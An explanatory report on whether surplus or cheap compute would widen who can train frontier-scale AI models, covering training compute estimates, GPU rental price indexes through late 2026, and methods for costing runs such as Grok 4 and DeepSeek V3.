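# How surplus or cheap compute would change who can train frontier-scale AI models

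## What a frontier training run needs and what counts as surplus compute

Compute is the computation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model and, by extension, the hardware that supplies it. The largest AI models need so much compute that only a few companies have trained one. Surplus compute loosely means chips that are cheap to rent, idle, or for sale because their owner is in financial trouble. A surplus might allow more organisations to train models as large as those of the leading laboratories.

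Surplus compute also matters to governments, because some of them use compute to govern AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is particularly well suited to this. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Large installations are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse a buyer, the amount of computing is measurable, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of chip production. A surplus would not make chips harder to count, but suppliers with unused capacity would have less reason to turn customers away.

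### Training, running and the units of compute

A large AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer feeds it a piece of data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text, or token, and the developer repeats this step over trillions of tokens. This first stage is called pretraining. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements come increasingly from post-training and from letting a finished model use more computing power when answering, though more compute in pretraining still helps.

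The unit of training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that training the model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

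AI chips are rented by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour, rather than by the FLOP. The usual reference chip is the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 246 million H100-hours by Epoch AI's estimate, equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for a little over 100 days. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, the share of that speed that the run turns into useful work. If Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Epoch AI also estimates, each chip averaged around 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, somewhat over half of the H100's peak at the 16-bit precision common in training. This figure is rough, because both estimates rely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague.

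Those 100,000 chips have to work on the same model at the same time. Each processes part of the data or holds part of the model, and the chips exchange results repeatedly throughout the run. Here, a cluster means a group of AI chips on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. Sastry and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any compute that can be treated as a single system even if its parts are far apart, but they note that developers usually concentrate chips in large data centres because communication over distance is inefficient. The same number of GPU-hours may therefore be enough for a training run or not, depending on where the chips are and what connects them.

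Running a finished model, called inference, is less demanding in this respect. One copy of a model needs a modest group of chips, and a company that serves millions of users runs many copies that exchange little data with each other. Scattered chips that would make a poor training cluster can therefore still earn money by answering users' queries, so an owner with spare capacity can use it for inference before having to look for someone who wants to train a model.

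A laboratory's development compute includes the final training run, which produces the released model, and the experiments, smaller trial models and failed runs that come before it. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute spending at all three developers it compared, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. A newcomer with enough chips for one final run of the same size would therefore match only part of the laboratory's work, and would have to get the run right with far less practice.

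### The size of known runs

Epoch AI's estimates put the better-known runs on one scale:

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Firmness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
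| Grok-3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Significant uncertainty |

Few developers publish these numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them where it can from parameters and data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Where it can't, it sometimes infers compute from a model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Models close together in the table may therefore be in the wrong order, but the gap between the top and bottom is more certain. Grok 4 used roughly 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, and even if each estimate were off by a factor of three in the direction that exaggerates the gap, Grok 4 would still have used more than twice as much.

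No comparably reliable estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, whose developers publish neither the parameters nor the training details. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still named Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, more than a year after the model's release. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. Informal online estimates put some 2026 models at around 10²⁷ FLOP, but they use assumed chip counts and run lengths. A run of that size was feasible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and a fifth of that, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, would perform about 10²⁷ operations. This doesn't show whether OpenAI carried out such a run, but it means that Grok 4 may not be the largest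 run to date.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well they predict text after pretraining. Perplexity reflects the result of pretraining and does not reveal how many operations went into it. It does show that pretraining and usefulness can be only loosely connected. GPT-5.2 barely differed from GPT-4 on this measure, though GPT-4 was almost three years older, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

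Total training compute can mislead in the same way. Each GPT model before GPT-5 used more compute than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-5 likely broke this pattern because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if the pattern had continued. "Frontier-scale" here means using about as much compute as the largest known runs of the same period, though a smaller model may well be better.

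### Matching GPT-4 and matching the leaders

Who could train a frontier model if compute were cheap depends on what "frontier" means. It can mean a fixed level, such as the compute used to train GPT-4, or whatever level the leading developers have reached at the time.

Many developers have already reached the fixed level. In Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, eight had at least one model whose estimated training compute matched or exceeded GPT-4's: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China. Lowering the threshold to half of GPT-4's compute adds Nvidia, Huawei, the Saudi oil company Aramco and the start-up Inflection. This happened within about two years, without a glut of compute.

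Only two of those twelve, xAI and Anthropic, had an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic's was speculative. The true count may be higher, because Epoch AI gave no estimate for recent models from Google and OpenAI. The frontier had advanced while the other developers were catching up. Epoch AI's definition accounts for this by counting a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it was published. Training compute at that frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, a developer that could pay for a run the size of Grok 4 in mid-2025 and stayed at that size would have about a fifth of the leaders' compute a year later and a twenty-fifth the year after.

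The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows in this way. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data, and the institute's trends extrapolate to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If some dangerous ability appears at a given level of compute, the fixed threshold matters, even if the leaders are far ahead by the time others reach it. The frontier matters more if the concern is that a few companies will dominate the most advanced AI, since many developers reaching GPT-4's level would do little to prevent that.

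### Three conditions called surplus

The word "surplus" is also ambiguous. It can refer to low rental prices, idle hardware or owners in financial distress. Three invented cases show that each of these can occur without the other two.

Suppose a new chip does twice the work of an H100 for the same hourly rent. H100 owners have to halve their prices to keep their customers. At the lower price, customers find new uses for the chips, so none sit idle. The owners, who paid cash for the chips years ago, can still cover electricity and staff, so they don't need to sell them.

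Large amounts of hardware can sit idle during a shortage. Suppose a ministry buys 20,000 chips for a national data centre, but the grid connection comes a year late. The ministry's finances are sound, but its chips sit in a warehouse while companies elsewhere pay record rents for compute. Shorter delays are routine. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which some 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. Anyone who counted the difference as surplus would have found four to eight million spare H100-equivalents just before a year in which supply was tight.

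As an example of distress, suppose a company has borrowed two billion dollars to buy chips and rented them all to a single laboratory at a good price. When the loan falls due, the company can't refinance because lenders no longer want to lend to the sector. It has to sell the chips, even though they are all in use and rents are high. The laboratory keeps using them throughout the sale and then pays rent to the new owner.

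These conditions would help different people. Low rents help anyone who has money and a supplier willing to rent to them. Idle chips help only if their owner is willing to rent them out and they have power and a suitable network. A distressed sale changes who owns the hardware, but it may not help a would-be trainer until the existing leases run out. A surplus is also not guaranteed. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, most likely because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

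### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Any surplus would belong to whoever owns the chips, and a few companies own most of them. The largest owners are the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. They can pay for chips with profits from their other businesses, and they can often use spare chips internally, for instance on the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

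AI laboratories develop the leading models but do not necessarily own the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, while Google and Meta, which are hyperscalers with laboratories inside them, mostly own theirs. xAI has been both a customer and a supplier. In 2026 it agreed to lease its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks the five laboratories with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

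Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, which they often buy with borrowed money. A prominent example is CoreWeave, whose customers include Meta and Anthropic. Neoclouds are the chip owners most exposed to falling rental prices and to lenders becoming more cautious, because they have no other business, such as a search engine or online shop, to cover losses in a bad year.

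Governments own compute themselves, and Sastry and colleagues describe how states also invest in domestic compute and subsidise access for organisations outside the big technology companies. These include universities, which tend to own small clusters and depend on grants, public machines or rented time for anything bigger. Universities would therefore probably gain from cheap compute, though perhaps not at frontier scale.

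If 100,000 H100s can train a model of Grok 4's size in about 100 days, the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation at the end of 2025 could in principle have carried out more than 150 such runs at once, so the total number of chips is not what keeps most of these organisations from a frontier-scale run. But nearly all of those chips were in use for other work, and many were in places where they could not have trained one model together. Whether a surplus would let new developers train frontier-scale models therefore depends on whether compute is in fact cheap, what a whole run costs beyond chip rental, and whether spare chips can be joined into a cluster that will finish the job. If they can, newcomers might catch up, or the leaders might use the same cheap chips to pull further ahead. It also matters who ends up with the assets when owners fail, as they did in earlier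 infrastructure busts, and whether governments would be among the buyers. A surplus also raises the questions of whether the price of compute is what holds back small or malicious actors, whether providers short of customers would still check who is renting from them, and whether legal thresholds based on training compute would still cover the models they were meant for.

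## Checking whether compute is cheap

An H100 has several rental prices at any one time. The list price is the rate a provider advertises, usually for on-demand use, where the customer can start and stop at will. Cloud companies use "spot price" to mean a discounted rate on chips they can take back at short notice, while traders use it for any short-term rental that starts immediately. Providers and customers negotiate one-year contract prices privately for a fixed number of chips, typically with a quarter of the money due in advance.

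*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that most of the money is in contracts rather than on-demand rentals. On-demand providers rarely change their list prices. These prices lag behind demand because providers raise them only after their chips are full and they expect to keep the chips full at the higher rate. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because ordinary customers compete for them with large buyers who need extra capacity. AI laboratories mostly sign four- or five-year contracts for blocks of at least 50 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips.

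### How the indexes work

SemiAnalysis publishes two H100 price series that are easy to confuse. The first covers one-year contracts. Every month the firm surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers, and reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It checks the answers against transactions, including a few it arranged. The firm also sells the detailed data and helps laboratories find chips, so it knows the market well but has a commercial interest in it.

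The second series is a composite. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes it as an hourly weighted average of prices from across the market, with implausible jumps filtered out. Hyperscalers' prices get more weight than those of neoclouds and marketplaces. For the H100, SemiAnalysis also blends in data from its contract survey. The composite is useful for gauging the general level of prices, but it mixes different products and isn't the price any particular customer pays.

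Ornn, a company that tracks compute prices, bases its index only on completed transactions, which excludes advertised prices that nobody pays. But the index follows the spot market, so it may miss prices in longer private contracts. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports plans for futures that would let chip owners and renters insure themselves against changes in the index.

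None of these is the accepted standard. When CF Benchmarks (2026) launched its own H100 index in July, it noted that no single transparent reference price was widely established. S&P Global Energy, whose Platts division assesses commodity prices, has since added daily assessments for four Nvidia chips.

### Why quotes for the same chip differ

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compiles list prices from 75 providers. On 5 November 2026, prices for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. Part of the gap exists because offers differ in processors, memory, networking, region and service terms. Some of the listed chips may not be available.

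Rental prices also depend on the terms. For H100-generation chips and their near contemporaries, Sarı found that interruptible capacity cost about 46% less than on-demand capacity from the same provider. The discount is useful only if the job can stop and restart without losing much work. Completed deals can also be well below advertised rates. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the $2.74 figure with a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same October week.

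The cheapest listing is a particularly poor guide. In September 2026, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed an H100 from $0.158 an hour, about 4% of the on-demand median that Sarı recorded in November. Even if someone could rent one chip at that price, thousands more might not be available on the same terms.

### The H100 price record

The usual account of H100 prices starts from a peak of about $8 an hour, which LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* dates to early 2024. The readings since then come from different kinds of price:

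| Period | Kind of price | Dollars per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Early 2024 | Reported peak hourly rate | about 8.00 | LeoDex |
| First quarter of 2024 | Composite | 5.78 | SemiAnalysis |
| First quarter of 2024 | One-year contract | 2.80 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | Composite | 2.84 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | Composite | 2.80 | SemiAnalysis |
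| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | One-year contract | 2.40 | SemiAnalysis |
| Mid-October 2026 | Neocloud transactions | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised rate | 3.53 | EconoTimes |
| Early November 2026 | Median reserved list price | 3.26 | Sarı |
| Early November 2026 | Median on-demand list price | 3.92 | Sarı |

The one-year figures are midpoints of SemiAnalysis's ranges. In October 2025, for example, the range was $1.45 to $1.95.

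The drop of almost 80% from $8 to $1.70 compares a peak hourly rate with a contract price. One-year contract prices fell by about 44%, from a midpoint of $3.05 in the first half of 2023. The composite fell by 57%, from $6.62 in the second half of 2023. It was already lower by early 2024, so the $8 rate may have been what the most desperate customers paid after the overall market had begun to ease.

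The rows for autumn 2026 don't continue the one-year series either. They show that H100s were not getting dramatically cheaper, but the difference between $2.40 in April and $3.92 in November doesn't mean the price rose.

### Why rents fell and then rose

Rents fell in 2024 and 2025 largely because supply caught up with demand. The consultancy IntuitionLabs points to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and to the spread of H100 rental from a handful of hyperscalers to more than two dozen specialist clouds. SemiAnalysis describes providers with plenty of spare chips cutting prices to keep them rented before the next generation arrived. An owner has already paid for the hardware, so almost any rent above the cost of electricity and staff is better than none.

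Some of the earlier demand had also been temporary. *H100 prices are melting UP*, from Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, revisits the newsletter's October 2024 account, which attributed the drop in prices to a small bubble bursting. Start-ups that had reserved more chips than they needed resold the remaining time, competing with the providers they had rented from. Fewer small firms trained models from scratch, because adapting an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, cost much less.

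Many in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips, which do the same work at a lower cost, became common. But demand for running models grew faster than expected in late 2025. SemiAnalysis attributes the further increase in demand in early 2026 to image and video generation and, more visibly, to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps and so use far more computation than a single answer does.

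Supply was tightening at the same time. Memory prices rose sharply, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had increased. Some operators delayed or abandoned new installations because the expected return no longer justified the expense. Laboratories renewed leases on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

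The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, while the composite barely moved. An H100 rented for $2.35 an hour, less than in 2023, but was almost impossible to find. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out.

Spot prices moved in the opposite direction for a while. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report on Ornn's figures, says that rents for the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, dropped to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter. The B200 then rose abruptly, from $2.31 an hour on Ornn's index in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz. Spot prices alone would have suggested a glut in February, when contract customers were already struggling to find chips.

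Share prices can also mislead someone checking whether compute is cheap. SemiAnalysis noted in spring 2026 that shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near the bottom of their recent range, even though rents were rising. A neocloud's share price also depends on its borrowing costs and on what investors expect its chips to earn years from now, so it can fall while compute is scarce.

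### Autumn 2026

The increases continued into the autumn. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Nebius would raise its on-demand rates from 1 October, taking the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 and the H200 from $4.50 to $5.40. The B200 would go from $7.15 to $8.50 and the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. These are list prices at one company, but a provider with many idle chips would be unlikely to raise them by about 20%.

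The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn's data in a post on how much rents had risen since January. Two reports of the post give different figures. Asianet Newsable reports rises of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian report gives 143%, 111% and 54%, and 9% for the much older A100.

The disagreement probably comes from a second measure in the post. Asianet Newsable also gives a range of 9% to 143%, but as how far rents exceeded a straight-line depreciation path, on which a chip loses its value evenly over six years. On that path, a rent would fall by about an eighth in nine months. An H100 rent that had instead risen by 35% would be about 54% above the path, which matches the Russian figure.

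The same calculation doesn't work for the H200. If its rent had risen by 160% since January, it would have to be more than 160% above a path that started at the January rent and then declined. The path may not start at the January rent, or one of the figures may be wrong. In both versions, though, H100 rents rose by at least a third and H200 rents more than doubled.

H100 rents in China were steady in October. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported a provider asking 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour on a five-year lease, or about $2.20 at the late-November exchange rate. The asking price for a one-year lease was slightly higher, at about 15.10 yuan. All 19 of SMM's compute indexes had been flat for four trading days. These rents were close to American contract prices earlier in the year, although China also had idle data centres.

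Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), however, repeats a *South China Morning Post* report that rents in China for the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, had risen by almost 10% since mid-November. On 16 November the United States had closed a loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced Nvidia chips in other countries. Chinese customers then had fewer places to rent these chips, and data centres in South-East Asia had chips they could no longer rent to them.

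### The fall in late November

As late as 17 November, Nvidia was saying that rents for its chips had risen. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that customers renewing multiyear leases on H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. She also said that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's introduction. Nvidia benefits when customers believe its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" gives the largest increase rather than the average.

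Two weeks later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. It reported that multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within a few weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of the same article, attributes that figure to a single executive at a company that sells inference. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had signed leases of three to five years at up to 20% below the October average.

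NOWnews also describes an event for trading chip contracts where 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had rented. On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who described the same practice. This resembles the resale of reservations that helped push H100 rents down in 2024, though neither account gives the number of chips involved.

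The indexes fell by less than the executive's figure. Parekh (2026) collected Ornn's readings in the newsletter post *AI*. The B300 was down 24% since mid-October, while the H200 was down 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November. If H200 rents had risen by 143% before falling 16%, they would still be about twice their January level.

Some GPU rental prices were rising. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200, H100 and H200 all gained in the week to 28 November, while the B300 fell to $10.85 an hour. Freedom Bunker cites another tracker that also showed the B300 falling, but put it at only $7.19 an hour at about the same time, down 7% since October.

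The reported causes are extra supply and weaker demand. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), from a Chinese financial news agency, says that the new export rule created a short-term surplus in the American market, and that higher financing costs and delays in building data centres had reduced AI companies' demand for chips. A company that can't borrow, or has nowhere to install servers, may not buy chips even if its customers want more compute. That makes hardware cheaper for a buyer with cash and a working data centre. If it also means that fewer data centres open next year, rents could rise again.

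On the other hand, a lot more supply is coming. Parekh cites a June estimate from JPMorgan that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If there is enough power and building space for those chips, the November fall in prices could be the start of a longer one. A few weeks of prices are too few to tell, particularly since NOWnews reports a small rebound in the last days of the month.

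### Small lots, old chips and large clusters

SpaceX, now the parent company of xAI, made the largest price cut of November, reducing its rate for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), a Vietnamese report, cites analysts at New Street Research, who thought SpaceX was bringing small customers closer to the rates that Anthropic and Google already had. They didn't see the cut as a collapse. The small customers had been paying extra because they had few alternatives.

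Musk said that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising, sometimes considerably, for large clusters with the fast networks that training needs, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). He was talking about his own company's product, so this is weak evidence about the market as a whole. But rents for small clusters can fall while rents for large ones rise, and a frontier-scale run needs far more than 5,000 chips.

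SpaceX was also looking for tenants for about 50,000 H200s, after SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease on them. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed this. Such a surplus could interest a newcomer because the chips are already in one cluster. The asking price was about $5 an hour, with access from early 2027. Parekh calls that 23% below the market rate of $6.53, but it is above the median H200 list price of $4.61 that Sarı had recorded a few weeks earlier, so whether the offer is cheap depends on which price it is compared with.

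Rents on older chips can also be misleading, because newer chips do more work in an hour. By Nvidia's published peak speeds, a B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100. In Sarı's November medians, a B200 cost about twice as much to rent, at $7.99 an hour compared with $3.92 for an H100. The B200 was therefore slightly cheaper per operation at equal utilisation. A developer might still choose H100s if enough of them were available in one place.

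## Working out what a frontier-scale run costs

A $2 difference in the hourly rent of an H100 hardly matters to someone renting eight chips for an afternoon. Over a run the size of Grok 4 it comes to almost half a billion dollars. Two short formulas turn a rental price into the price of a run:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the 3,600 seconds of an hour. A training run the size of GPT-4's, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would then take about 15 million H100-hours and cost about $25 million at $1.70 an hour.

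Utilisation affects the bill as much as the hourly price does. A team that achieves 20% of its chips' peak speed needs twice as many hours as one that achieves 40%, so it pays as much at $0.85 an hour as the other team pays at $1.70. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same formula and assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and links between chips. The same run would cost 2.3 times as much at 15% as at 35%. A newcomer with inexperienced engineers could therefore lose much of what it saves on cheap chips.

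### Pricing Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, so we can price a frontier-scale run without assuming a utilisation. The last column of the table shows the cost if the run took 351 million hours, which the formula gives for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| Price per H100-hour | Where the price comes from | Cost at 246 million hours | Cost at 351 million hours |
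|---:|---|---:|---:|
| $0.50 | Invented price for a deep glut | $123 million | $176 million |
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 | $418 million | $597 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 | $578 million | $825 million |
| $4.50 | Nebius's on-demand list price, October 2026 | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $8.00 | Reported peak, early 2024 | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion |

Epoch AI puts the cost at $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. It reached that figure both by multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 and by adding the cost of electricity to an estimate of how much value the chips lost during the run. The agreement between the two methods gives some support to the hourly cost but not to the number of chip-hours, because both use the same estimate of how many chips ran for how long.

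The cost of electricity also indicates how far rents could fall. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours, including cooling and the equipment around the chips, and assumes a price of $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Power alone would then have cost $25 million to $62 million, or 10 to 25 cents per H100-hour. An owner who charges less than that loses money by running the chips. Rent also has to cover staff, repairs and the building, so rents seem unlikely to stay much below $0.50 an hour for long.

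### Why 5 × 10²⁶ operations don't match 246 million hours

The two columns of costs differ by more than 40%, although both describe the same model. Epoch AI based the 246 million hours on what was known about the resources behind Grok-3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training for Grok 4, rather than on the FLOP estimate.

Together, the two estimates imply a utilisation of about 57% at 16-bit precision, which is high for so large a run. One possible explanation is that part of the training used 8-bit precision, as some developers do because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 trillion operations a second for 8-bit training. At 40% utilisation of that peak, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 229 million chip-hours, so a run that mixed the two formats could plausibly have taken 246 million.

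Reinforcement learning makes the mismatch worse. In this part of post-training, the model produces many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its parameters towards the attempts that score well. The chips spend much of their time generating text, which uses little of their computing capacity. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation in this stage is 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so they don't seem to have settled on a figure.

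If half of Grok 4's chip-hours went on pretraining at 40% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, all in 16-bit precision, the total would be only about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. The bill would not change, because a chip costs the same to rent however efficiently it runs. An estimate of chip-hours, where one exists, is therefore a better guide to a run's cost than an estimate of operations. The number of operations becomes a worse guide to cost as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

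### Owning the chips and renting them

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, compare two ways of accounting for a final run. The first is for developers that own their hardware. It charges the run only for the value that the chips, servers and network lose while the run is using them, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because new chips offer more performance for the same money. Their formula is approximately

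hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the value is falling when the run begins.

If a new H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, each hour of training uses up about $1.47 of its value. At that rate, 246 million hours use up about $360 million, but buying the 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion. Cottier and colleagues found a proportionally larger gap for GPT-4, at $40 million for the run and $800 million to acquire the hardware.

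The other method multiplies the hours by a cloud company's rental price. It is simpler, but its estimates were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think these estimates are usually too high for frontier models, because developers either own their chips or have private agreements at lower rates.

For a newcomer, however, the owned-hardware figure can be far too low. It assumes that the chips will have other work after the run, and it leaves out loan interest, the building and the people who run it. The building and its equipment are also expensive. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data centre requires $38 billion up front, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it, so halving the price of servers would cut the total by only 30%.

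A glut would also invalidate the assumption that chips lose value smoothly. If their resale price suddenly halved, a company that had bought them a year earlier would still record a high cost for its training run, while a competitor could rent the same chips for less than ever. In 2026, rents rose instead, so old H100s held their value better than the method assumes.

Rental prices can also understate what a newcomer would pay. The table assumes that a developer can rent 100,000 chips for just over 100 days. If the owner requires a one-year contract, the developer must pay for 876 million chip-hours, or about $1.5 billion at $1.70 an hour. The final run would use only 28% of those hours. The rest have value if the developer has experiments to run or users to serve, or can sublet the chips, but subletting is hardest in a glut.

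Even a large, experienced laboratory pays different rates for compute. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, but in 2026 it also bought $5 billion of short-term compute to meet demand. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says this compute costs significantly more than the company's long-term agreements. Applying either rate to all of Anthropic's hours would therefore give the wrong cost.

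### The $5.6 million model

The best-known price of a training run is the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million H800-hours, at an assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data, but many people took it for the cost of creating the model.

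DeepSeek's figure for GPU-hours is credible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those 37 billion, the usual rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 14.8 trillion training tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a more detailed formula to estimate 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes a lower hourly cost.

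V3's training run was also much smaller than frontier-scale runs. On the higher of these estimates, it used less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute and less than 1% of Grok 4's. The low price is a sign of efficient engineering, but it can't be compared directly with the cost of Grok 4 because the runs differed so much in size.

DeepSeek's total consists of 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and only 5,000 for post-training. Post-training took so few hours partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. The total excludes the training of that R1 model and the purchase of a cluster. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $80 million at the $40,000 per chip assumed above.

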